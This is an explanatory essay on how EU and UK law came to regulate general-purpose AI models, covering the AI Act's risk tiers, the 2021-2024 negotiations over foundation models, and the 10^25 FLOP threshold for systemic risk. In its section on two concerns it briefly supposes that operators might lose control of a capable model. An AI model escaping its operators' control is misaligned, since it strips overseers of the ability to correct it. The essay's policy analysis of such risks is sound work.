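# How EU and UK AI regulation has responded to foundation models and the prospect of artificial general intelligence

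## Risk-based regulation and why general-purpose models did not fit it

The European Union and the United Kingdom began by regulating artificial intelligence (AI) according to its use. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act), which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and the EU adopted in 2024, classifies AI systems by purpose and imposes heavy duties on those used for purposes such as hiring, lending and policing. The UK passed no equivalent statute and left AI to its existing regulators. Neither approach fitted large models, such as those behind ChatGPT, that have no single purpose. Since 2023 both have added measures aimed at the models themselves, the EU through binding law and the UK mainly through a state testing institute that companies work with voluntarily. These measures are meant to address both the harm that AI systems already do and the harm that far more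 capable systems might do later.

### How regulation by use works

Regulation by use attaches a rule to the intended purpose of a product, including software, and places the duty on whoever markets or uses it for that purpose. Medical-device law, for example, applies to a scalpel because its maker sells it for surgery, but not to a kitchen knife made from the same steel. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the 2021 proposal, an AI system's high-risk status follows from its intended purpose, as in existing product safety law.

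The European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021) defines a system's purpose as the use that the provider intends, including the context and conditions, as the provider states them in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider is the company that develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider therefore writes the description that largely decides which rules it must follow. The 2021 draft also set duties for the organisation that runs the system, which it called the "user" and the final Act calls the deployer.

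The European Commission's *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021), the press release that accompanied the proposal, set out four levels of risk.

| Level | Examples from April 2021 | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring by governments; talking toys that encourage children to do dangerous things | Ban |
| High | CV-sorting software, exam scoring, credit scoring, robot-assisted surgery | Strict duties before sale |
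| Limited | Chatbots | People must know that they are dealing with a machine |
| Minimal | Spam filters, AI in video games | No new duties |

The memorandum counts only three levels because it combines the bottom two, but this makes no practical difference. Nearly all of the proposal's requirements apply to high-risk systems. A system could qualify as high-risk in two ways. It could be a safety component of a product that already needed an outside inspection, such as a medical device, or it could appear on a list of sensitive uses in Annex III. The European Commission described that list as a limited number of systems whose risks had already materialised or were likely to soon. The Commission could add new uses later, but only within the areas the annex already named.

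A provider of a high-risk system had to run a risk management process, check its data, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and confirm before sale that the system met the requirements. For most Annex III uses, including hiring, the provider did this last check itself.

There was a good case for regulating AI by risk. A spam filter and a tool that predicts reoffending may use the same statistical technique, but the harm it can do depends on where it is used. The Commission considered mandatory requirements for all AI systems regardless of risk, but chose to bind high-risk systems and leave the rest to voluntary codes. Most respondents to its public consultation, which drew 1,215 contributions, favoured a risk-based approach over blanket regulation. The Commission called the framework "comprehensive and future-proof in its fundamental regulatory choices".

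Like the EU, the UK started from how AI is used and who is responsible for that use, but it relied on much less law. A government white paper of March 2023 left AI to existing regulators, with the Information Commissioner's Office covering personal data, the Equality and Human Rights Commission covering discrimination, and the Financial Conduct Authority covering finance. A British employer whose software discriminates against women is therefore answerable under the Equality Act 2010, as it would be if a human recruiter had done the same. The UK had no list of high-risk uses and required no conformity check before sale.

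### A language model inside a hiring tool

Suppose a developer trains a large language model on text from the web and sells access to it. The developer states no purpose for the model beyond producing text. A vendor then writes instructions that make the model read CVs and score each applicant, adds an interface, and sells the product to employers. A hospital buys it to shortlist nurses.

The hiring tool is a clear example of a high-risk system. The Commission named CV-sorting software as high-risk in 2021, and the final Act kept recruitment on the list because, as the European Union's *Recital 57* explains, such systems can affect people's career prospects and livelihoods. Having a manager sign off each shortlist would not exempt the hospital's tool. According to the summary in Angene (2026), *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, a tool can count as high-risk under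 the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines if it materially influences an employment decision, even if a human makes the final one.

Under the 2021 draft, the language model on its own is not a high-risk system because its developer has stated no hiring purpose for it. The developer therefore has none of the high-risk duties. The draft had no separate category for models, and "model" was not among its 44 defined terms.

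The vendor is therefore the provider, and the recitals of the European Commission's proposal state that the provider takes responsibility whether or not it designed the system. Article 10 requires the training data behind a high-risk system to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", and the provider must examine it for possible biases. But the vendor has never seen the training data, which the developer holds and may well regard as a trade secret. A breach of Article 10 would still expose the vendor to the proposal's top tier of fines, up to €30 million or 6% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, which is the same ceiling that applies to companies that sell banned systems.

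The vendor can test for bias by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and comparing the scores, and the draft did not require it to test beyond what the intended purpose called for. But such a test finds only a bias that someone thought to look for. It does not show which part of the training data produced the bias, and the vendor cannot retrain the model to remove it. The vendor can reword its instructions to the model, or adjust the model with further training if the developer permits, and then test again.

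Article 10 would have been hard to apply to the developer of a general-purpose model, and this is where the lack of an intended purpose matters most. The draft tied data quality to the people on whom the provider intended the system to be used and the setting in which it would run. A provider can check whether data is representative of applicants for nursing jobs in Ireland, for example, if that is the system's intended use. But even a developer with full access to its own data would not know which population to check a general-purpose model's data against, because someone else chose the use later. Requirements on accuracy and logging also depended on purpose.

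The knowledge needed to check the tool is also split along the supply chain. The developer knows the data and how it trained the model, the vendor knows the product, and the hospital knows its applicants and sees which of them the tool rejects. No one party could do the whole check, but the draft put nearly all of it on the vendor. The hospital's main duties were to follow the instructions, watch for problems, make sure that the data it entered was relevant, and keep logs.

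Product law has long dealt with suppliers. A car maker that buys brake discs, for example, gets what it needs from the supplier by contract. This works less well for general-purpose models. A brake supplier knows what its product is for and can test it for that use, while a model developer may not know how customers will use its model. A small software vendor also has little leverage over a large AI developer that sells to thousands of customers on standard terms. In a recital to its 2021 proposal, the European Commission wrote that suppliers of software, data and "pre-trained models" should cooperate "as appropriate" with providers. Recitals explain a law but create no duty by themselves. The final text has a firmer version in Recital 85, under which providers of general-purpose systems should "closely cooperate" with the providers of high-risk systems built on them.

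Article 28 of the draft pushed responsibility further from the developer. Anyone who changed the intended purpose of a high-risk system became its provider, and the original provider no longer counted as one. This is sensible for ordinary products, since a company that turns a warehouse robot into a surgical one should be responsible for how it performs in surgery. With a language model, however, it moves the duty away from the only company able to fix the fault. If the hospital skips the vendor and a manager pastes CVs into a general chatbot, it is hard to identify any provider, because the chatbot's maker never sold a hiring tool and the clause on changed purposes covered only systems that were already high-risk.

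The last difficulty is that **one flaw can be copied into many products**. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a paper on engineering standards for these models, describes an ordinary commercial practice in which a company creates a model, someone modifies it and adds safety components, and several different systems result. If the model marks down foreign qualifications, fifty hiring tools built on it may do the same, as may a program that grades essays and another that drafts letters to loan applicants. Each vendor tests its own product for its own purpose. A regulator that finds the fault in one tool can order that vendor to correct it, but this does not fix the other forty-nine. Members of the European Parliament gave this as their reason for regulating such models in 2023, when Out-Law News reported that they pointed to the models' "growing importance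 to many downstream applications and systems".

The British arrangement also left a gap, though in a different place. The equality regulator could pursue the employer, and the data protection regulator could also act against the developer if the training data included personal information. But no regulator was responsible for the model itself, and each saw only the part of the problem in its own field.

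EU member states noticed early that general-purpose models did not fit the risk-based approach. Seven months after the original proposal, the Council of the European Union's compromise text, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), added an article on general purpose AI systems.

### Foundation models, frontier AI and AGI

Participants in the debate that followed used half a dozen overlapping terms, and some of the confusion comes from treating them as interchangeable.

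*Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) distinguishes an AI *model*, which is the trained algorithm alone, from an AI *system*, which adds the parts that make the model usable, such as a user interface. The hospital's screening tool is a system with a language model inside it.

Researchers at Stanford University coined the term **foundation model** in August 2021, four months after the Commission published its proposal. It means a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. The Parliament's committees adopted nearly the same definition in 2023, but the final Act does not use the term as a category, so it carries no legal duty.

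The Act does use the category **general-purpose AI model**, or GPAI model. Under *Recital 97*, a model qualifies if it "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into a variety of other systems, however its maker sells it. Most foundation models will meet this test, which depends on what the model can do. An earlier version from the Council, which *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) presents alongside the Parliament's, defined "general purpose AI" as a *system* that its provider *intends* for generally applicable functions such as speech recognition or translation, so a dictation program might have qualified. *Generative AI* refers to models that produce text, images or other content, and *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI* (2024) notes that a foundation model need not generate anything.

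**Frontier AI** is the UK government's term for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model can leave the frontier when a rival releases a better one. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) equates frontier AI with what the Act calls GPAI models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most advanced models. The terms are equivalent for many purposes, but the EU term is a legal status with its own test and duties, while the UK term is a description. Other definitions include danger. RCG's *Position Paper*, which a policy group wrote for the final negotiations on the Act, defines a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that "could possess dangerous capabilities", which would exclude a very capable model with no prospect of causing severe harm.

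**Artificial general intelligence** (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and **superintelligence** means AI that far exceeds them across that work. AGI has no agreed definition, and people who use the term disagree about whether any system has reached it or is close. Neither term is a category in the AI Act. A model can be general-purpose in law and still do most of its tasks worse than a competent person, but the similarity between the terms "general-purpose AI" (GPAI) and "artificial general intelligence" misleads many readers. A rule for GPAI models is therefore not a rule for AGI, though any AGI built as a single model would very probably fall under it.

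### Two concerns

Regulators have weighed two kinds of danger in deciding what to do about these models. *Deployed harms* come from systems already in use and include discrimination in hiring, breaches of privacy, fraud, and abusive images. The 2021 proposal was mostly about these harms, such as those from the CV tool, as the wording on Annex III shows. *General-capability risks* grow with what a model can do, whatever its intended use. A model might help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack, or its operators might lose control of it.

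Regulation by use can address deployed harms to some extent, because there is usually a product, a seller and an injured person. It is much less effective against general-capability risks. No company markets a model as a weapons assistant, so there is no such intended purpose to regulate. The draft required providers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but only if their systems were already high-risk. The same model can also pose both kinds of danger, and a measure against one may do nothing about the other. For example, swapping the names on CVs can test a model for bias, but not for whether it could help with cyberattacks.

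The second concern gained ground as the models improved. The chatbots of 2022 mostly answered one message at a time. By late 2026 leading developers were selling AI agents, which take a goal and work through many steps towards it, using other software as they go. The more a system can do without a person directing each step, the less its seller's description reveals about what might go wrong. *Regulating AI Agents*, a legal study from March 2026, describes the Act's approach as arguably suitable for traditional AI and even for generative AI, but finds that it rests on tacit assumptions that systems have clear boundaries when they go into use, that their risks stay fairly stable, and that the people responsible have clearly divided roles. It also finds that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily as high-risk ones.

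## How general-purpose models entered the EU AI Act, 2021 to 2024

An EU law of this kind needs the agreement of the Council of the European Union, made up of ministers from national governments, and the directly elected European Parliament. Each settles its own version of the Commission's proposal. In the Council, the country holding the presidency, which rotates every six months, drafts the compromise texts. Negotiators from the Council, Parliament and Commission then negotiate the final text in closed meetings called trilogues. Between 2021 and 2024, these bodies changed their positions several times on what a model developer should have to do.

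| Date | Text | What it meant for a model developer |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Slovenian presidency's compromise | No duties, unless it sold the system for a regulated purpose |
| May 2022 | French presidency's draft | Most high-risk duties, unless it ruled out high-risk uses |
| December 2022 | Council's general approach | High-risk duties in a form to be decided later |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Separate binding duties for every foundation model |
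| November 2023 | French, German and Italian paper | A published description of each model, with no penalties at first |
| December 2023 | Provisional deal | Light duties for all GPAI models, heavier ones for a few |

### Three drafts in the Council

In its compromise text of 29 November 2021, the Slovenian presidency of the Council of the European Union accepted that general-purpose systems had no intended purpose, and therefore proposed that placing one on the market should not by itself trigger any requirement of the Act. A new Article 52a would have put the duties on anyone who used the system for a regulated purpose under their own name, or built it into a regulated product, with or without modifying it. In the hospital example, the hiring tool's vendor would have remained the provider, and the recitals still contained only a request that the language model's developer cooperate.

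Under this approach, a developer that sold only access to its model would have had no duties as a provider, whatever its customers built. A developer that sold its own model as a CV-screening tool would still have become a provider, so Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* slightly overstates the exemption when it describes it as excluding all general-purpose systems from the Act.

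Lilian Edwards, a law professor, criticised the Slovenian text in an opinion for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. She wrote that Article 52a removed liability from the large suppliers that control the data and the model, and did nothing about the downstream company's lack of control over them. Open Future, a European think tank, quotes her argument in *AI Act and Open Source*, its timeline of the negotiations.

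France took over the presidency in January 2022 and reversed the approach. Its draft of 13 May, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil établissant des règles* (2022), deleted Article 52a and inserted Articles 4a to 4c. These covered any general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as a component of one, which would include practically every large language model. Developers would have had to run a risk management process, write technical documentation and instructions, and meet the requirements on data quality, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The draft did not apply the high-risk rules on logging and human oversight to them. They would have checked their own compliance and had to give downstream providers the information they needed, subject to protection for trade secrets.

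Developers still needed to know what to check their data against. Under Article 4b of the French draft, "intended purpose" meant any possible high-risk use, so a developer would have had to check whether its data was representative of job applicants, borrowers, exam candidates and criminal suspects. Later that year, the US government objected to the Council's approach in an informal paper that Open Future quotes. It warned that applying the risk-management duties to all general-purpose providers would be "technically difficult and in some cases impossible", partly because suppliers may see little of how customers use their systems.

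Article 4c exempted a developer from Article 4b if it explicitly excluded high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. If it learned of "statistically significant trends" of misuse, it had to take measures to prevent more. Small and medium-sized companies were exempt from Article 4b altogether.

For a large developer, the cheapest response might have been to forbid hiring, lending and every other listed use. While the Council was settling its position, BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, warned that broad regulation would leave Europe "cut off" from systems that use general-purpose AI in high-risk areas. Lobby groups often give such warnings, but Article 4c made this one plausible. The hospital's vendor might have found that no major developer would let it build a hiring tool.

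The Czech presidency, which followed in July 2022, kept the three articles but postponed their effect. The Council of the European Union unanimously adopted the Czech text on 6 December 2022 as its general approach, or agreed negotiating position. This version was broader than the French one because Article 4b now referred to the whole chapter of high-risk requirements, including logging and human oversight. But none of these requirements would bind a developer until the Commission passed an implementing act, a form of secondary legislation, adapting them to general-purpose systems. The Commission would have up to 18 months after the Act entered into force to pass it.

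According to the cover note from the Council of the European Union, a consultation and a detailed impact assessment would come first, and member states would "keep the final say". The Council also tightened the exit clause to require that a developer exclude "all" high-risk uses. The French text had said "any", which could have let a developer avoid the duties by excluding just one. By the end of 2022, the governments agreed that model developers should have duties but had not decided what those duties would involve.

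### ChatGPT and the pressure on Parliament

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, too late to shape the Council's text, which the member states' ambassadors had agreed on 18 November, but it mattered a great deal in Parliament. In April 2022, Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, had unveiled a draft report with no amendments on general-purpose AI. A year later they were writing an entire article on it. According to Open Future, the subject had been fairly marginal in the debate on the Act until ChatGPT appeared. However, Parliament's legal affairs committee had already proposed limited duties for the original providers of general-purpose systems in 2022.

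Before most of the public had heard of these models, civil-society groups had also been calling for the Act to cover them. In autumn 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published a letter from ten organisations, including European Digital Rights and Access Now. They argued that responsibility should fall on those with the most control and resources, because only a handful of wealthy companies build these systems and several hundred products may rely on one system. In spring 2023 the AI Now Institute, an American research group, published a brief signed by many AI researchers. The signatories argued that without rules at the development stage, developers could "profit from a distant downstream application while evading any corresponding responsibility".

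Other letters in 2023 made arguments that, unlike these, depended on AI becoming far more powerful. In March the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which called for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Benifei, Tudorache and other members of Parliament followed with a letter promising rules for powerful general-purpose AI. In May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

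The extreme-risk letters had little visible influence on the wording that Parliament went on to adopt. Its article on foundation models listed risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, but did not specifically mention weapons or loss of control. The letters probably made action on models more urgent but had little effect on what that action was.

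Large American developers wanted the duties to fall on other companies. In *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) reported for *TIME* that OpenAI had worked to weaken the Act while publicly calling for stronger regulation. The documents he relied on included a seven-page paper that OpenAI sent to Commission and Council officials in September 2022. The company wrote, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system" (reproduced in eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied*, 2023). Microsoft and Google had already argued that the strictest requirements should fall on companies that explicitly set out to apply AI to a high-risk use.

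The effect of this lobbying is less clear. Digital Watch's *OpenAI's lobbying efforts* judges that OpenAI succeeded, because the text that Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk and created a separate category for foundation models, as OpenAI had encouraged. (That text was Parliament's opening position for the trilogues, although Digital Watch calls it the final draft of the Act.) Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, quoted by International Business Times, said that OpenAI "got what they asked for".

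The outcome matched OpenAI's request, but that does not prove the request caused it. Parliament had its own good reasons not to treat a model like a hiring tool. OpenAI's success was also partial at best, since the separate category imposed binding duties on the company that made the model. Microsoft and Google had wanted their customers to bear those duties.

### Parliament's Article 28b

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023). The new Article 28b applied to the provider of any foundation model. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* quotes the definition, under which such a model "is designed for generality of output". A developer could no longer avoid the obligations by excluding high-risk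 uses, and its duties could take effect without an implementing act. Article 28b did not cover companies that only used a foundation model, as Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) explains, though the high-risk rules could still apply to them.

Under this article the developer had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks through design, testing and analysis, control the quality of its data sources, and write documentation that downstream companies could use to meet their own duties. It had to register the model in an EU database before release. According to Pingen, writing for the European criminal-law journal *eucrim*, providers of generative models also had to meet transparency obligations and build in safeguards against illegal content. They also had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

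Article 28b handled the problem of intended purpose better than the French draft did. The French draft applied duties designed for a particular use to every use at once, while Article 28b set duties for the model itself. The developer had to look for bias in the model and tell the vendor what it had found, but did not need to know that a hospital would one day use the model to shortlist nurses.

The weakness of Parliament's text was that it applied the same requirements to a small company's modest model as to GPT-4. The Council's French draft had spared small companies, but Parliament's did not give them the same relief. Parliament's exemption for open-source components also did not cover foundation models, even though Hugging Face, GitHub, Wikimedia, Creative Commons and others had written to the lead negotiators to ask for a broader exemption.

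The law firm Fieldfisher predicted in *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI* that if the proposed text were already in force, models such as GPT-3 and PaLM 2 would probably have to leave the market immediately. The Act would give companies time to prepare, but the prediction suggests how heavy the duties looked to lawyers advising the industry.

### The November 2023 paper

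By October the negotiators seemed to have found a compromise. According to the French news service Contexte, as quoted by Open Future, the Commission suggested orally at the trilogue of 2 and 3 October that all foundation models should follow basic practices such as documentation and testing. Models with significant impact would have further obligations, such as outside audits. One source said it was "not yet clear" how to identify these models, and another suggested size as a criterion.

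Then three of the largest member states, Italy, France and Germany, objected in a joint "non-paper" (the EU's name for an informal statement of position), which circulated in mid-November. *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) rejected both "un-tested norms" for foundation models and the two-tier approach. The three governments argued that the Act should regulate the application of AI and not the technology as such. They were willing to regulate general-purpose *systems*, but for the models underneath they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct".

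Under the paper's proposal, each developer would have to publish a model card, a short technical description of the model. The card would include information such as the number of parameters, the intended use and limits, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A governance body could write guidelines and check that the cards existed and were adequate, and companies could report suspected breaches to it. There would be no sanctions at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and failed to correct the breaches during an observation period of unspecified length, the EU could create a system of sanctions after a further impact assessment.

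Two young companies, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, explain much of the timing. Both were building foundation models and lobbied their governments against the rules. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), a law firm's commentary, attributes the reversal to pressure from domestic AI companies. The governments wrote that they wanted rules under which "European players can emerge". American developers had earlier argued for shifting the burden to their customers, and European governments were now defending a similar exemption to help European companies compete with those developers.

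The three governments also had unusual leverage because their countries hold nearly half of the EU's population, and with a fourth member state they could have blocked the Act. Parliament's officials walked out of a meeting, according to *EU AI Act draft consolidated text leaked online*, a report from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. With a European election due in June 2024, a long deadlock might have kept the Act from passing at all.

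### Binding rules or codes of conduct

There were substantial arguments for self-regulation, even though it was associated with lobbying. In 2023 there was no settled method for showing that a general-purpose model was safe enough, so a legal duty to reach an "appropriate" level of safety would have left companies guessing. A wrong guess would have harmed a start-up more than Google. Early rules might also have fixed immature testing methods in law. Two policy researchers, Alex Engler and Andrea Renda, had made a related argument in 2022 for the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank. They favoured a voluntary code of conduct for providers of general-purpose models and a full exemption for open-source AI.

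The main problem with the three governments' version is that a developer could have published a poor model card, or none, without any immediate penalty. Sanctions would have required repeated breaches, then a new impact assessment, and probably new legislation. Their central claim, that "the inherent risks lie in the application", also overlooks risks in the model itself. A model can be biased against foreign qualifications before any vendor builds a hiring tool with it, and a code of conduct gives the vendor no way to insist that the developer remove the bias.

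Supporters of binding rules argued from this last point that the law has to require what a small vendor lacks the leverage to obtain by contract, and that one duty on the developer can replace hundreds of incomplete checks downstream. Their opponents replied that compliance has a large fixed cost, so rules that bind everyone equally favour the biggest companies. BusinessEurope added that regulating general-purpose AI broadly "defies the logic of the risk-based approach" and asked for an impact assessment first. Parliament had no good answer on cost as long as Article 28b treated every foundation model alike. But the cost objection concerns how heavy the duties should be and who should bear them, and does not justify having no enforceable duties.

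### Why two tiers settled it

The Commission responded to the three governments with a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the duties, according to Taylor Wessing. The Spanish presidency then built on it. In its note for the final trilogue, the Council of the EU proposed that a new AI Office supervise models centrally, while national authorities would supervise AI systems. Negotiators were still bargaining over open-source models on 6 December, the day that trilogue began. In a draft from that day, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), the open-source exemption covers models whose weights and architecture are public, but some of the exceptions to it are in square brackets, which usually mark points not yet agreed.

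The trilogue ended with a political agreement on the Act on 8 December. According to a Euractiv report quoted by Open Future, all GPAI models would have transparency duties, including publishing a summary of their training data. Models with systemic risk would have heavier duties. A model would automatically fall into this group if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, and the AI Office could designate others. Open-source models would be exempt from most of the lighter duties, but would still need a copyright policy and a published summary of their training data. Those with systemic risk would not be exempt from the heavier duties.

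The two tiers worked because the objections to binding rules were mainly about cost, and complying would now cost little for most models. A start-up with a mid-sized model would have to do some paperwork, but not run the extensive safety programme that Article 28b had seemed to demand. The expensive duties fell on a few very large models, nearly all American at the time, whose makers could afford to comply. Open-source developers got much of the exemption they had asked for. Codes also survived, but as a way for companies to show that they were meeting legal duties and no longer as a substitute for them.

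Parliament gave up the idea that every foundation model needs the same scrutiny, but it kept the principle it cared about most, that developers would have enforceable duties because of what their models were, even if they never sold a high-risk product. The three governments had opposed this principle and had explicitly opposed the two tiers. They accepted the principle once it placed little practical burden on companies like Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

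Having two tiers also shifted the dispute from whether to regulate models to where to set the threshold between them, and negotiators can compromise more easily on a number than on a principle. In January 2024, according to IAPP, France was still considering whether it could assemble a blocking minority to win concessions. It thought the threshold for systemic risk was too low, which would put more models in that tier, and that the transparency duty was too broad. On 2 February, France backed down on both points and the ambassadors approved the text unanimously. Parliament followed in March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council gave its final approval in May.

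## How the EU decides which models pose systemic risk

The AI Act sorts GPAI models into the two tiers agreed in December 2023 mainly by training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP. Compute is easy to count but is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and it has become less reliable since negotiators chose the threshold because companies have changed how they build models.

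### The definitions and the two thresholds

Article 3(63) of the Act uses the same test of generality as Recital 97 to define a GPAI model, but excludes models in research or prototyping that have not yet reached the market. Developers cannot measure generality directly, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a simpler test. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

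The 10^23 threshold is based on a recital about models with at least a billion parameters, the values adjusted during training. The European Commission estimated the compute used to train eight small models at between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23. The model with the most parameters, 3.8 billion, had used the least compute, and one with only a billion had used the most, so parameter count alone would have been a poor test. The draft guidelines had set the threshold at 10^22, according to the law firm Freshfields. The Commission raised it because its examples below 10^23 were research models from universities and non-profits. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, had identified at least 201 models above the final threshold.

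The guidelines account for cases that the 10^23 FLOP test misclassifies. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP still counts as general-purpose if it does many different tasks well.

Two more definitions determine which models fall in the upper tier. Under Article 3(64), a model has high-impact capabilities if they "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk is a risk specific to those capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale along the supply chain. The impact may come from the model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

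Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that systemic risk in the Act works less as a concrete threshold than as a stand-in for uncertainty about these models. This is a fair criticism of the definition in Article 3(65), which a company could hardly apply to its own model with confidence. But under *Article 51* (European Commission), a GPAI model is classified as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, and it is presumed to have them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A company can therefore tell from its model's training compute whether the presumption applies, even if it does not know exactly what systemic risk means.

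### Notification, rebuttal and designation

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that its model will meet it. Companies reserve computing capacity well in advance, so the guidelines expect them to estimate the total computation before they begin pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of data. If the estimate exceeds 10^25, the notice is due then, possibly months before there is a finished model to test. The provider must give its estimate to two significant figures and explain its method.

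The provider may argue in the same notice that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. It must usually show, with actual or forecast benchmark scores, that the model is not among the most advanced. The European Commission has ruled out the argument that the provider's safeguards have dealt with the danger. Safeguards count towards a classified provider's duty to reduce risk, but do not remove the model from the tier. Otherwise a provider could avoid supervision of its safeguards by claiming that they are adequate. The tier's duties apply while the Commission considers the provider's argument. If the Commission accepts it, the model leaves the tier, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially.

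The Commission can also designate models that the compute test misses, if their capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after a warning from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. Some of the criteria, which are in Annex XIII of the Act, describe how the company built the model, and Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* highlights parameters, data, compute and modalities (the kinds of input and output the model handles). Others concern what the model can do and who uses it, including benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A provider can ask for reassessment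 after six months if it has new reasons.

These rules have changed little since 2025. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, mainly postponed the high-risk rules and added new prohibitions and enforcement tools, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The consolidated text of that date still contains the 10^25 presumption. The European Commission's download page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) lists only the July 2025 version. The AI Office has since answered frequent questions about compute thresholds and modified models. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes these answers as clarifying the existing rules.

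The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. According to a report summarised in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note from February 2026 made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for the year but lowered the priority of work on the systemic-risk criteria, which could correct the threshold.

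### Calculating a model's compute

For many large language models, the guidelines give a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, making a prediction takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, which brings the total to six.

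| Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate compute | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | No |

The first row matches the largest version of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* cites the same figure, about 3.8 × 10^25, from RTR, the Austrian regulator. The smaller model was trained on nearly as much data but has about a sixth of the parameters, so it falls below the threshold.

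The formula works for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the calculation should count only those. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that its V3 model of December 2024 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, and that it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. This gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold, although V3 was one of the strongest open-weight models of its time.

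A company can also estimate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed it achieves. For an Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, the European Commission assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach the 10^25 FLOP threshold in a little over 23 days. If an hour on one chip costs $2, the chip time would cost about $11 million, excluding staff, data and failed experiments. Quite a few companies can afford this, so the threshold now covers more than the handful of companies the negotiators had in mind.

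The total includes pre-training, later fine-tuning, and the compute a company uses to generate private training data, including any samples it throws away. It excludes safety testing and exploratory experiments whose results the company discards. An estimate may be off by up to 30%, which matters for models near the threshold. A company could in good faith estimate 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP for a model whose true total was 1.04 × 10^25, and conclude that it had nothing to notify.

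### Companies that modify a model

The Act does not specify when a company that adapts someone else's model becomes a model provider itself. Under the guidelines, it does if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The suggested test is whether the modification took **more than a third of the compute** that went into the original model.

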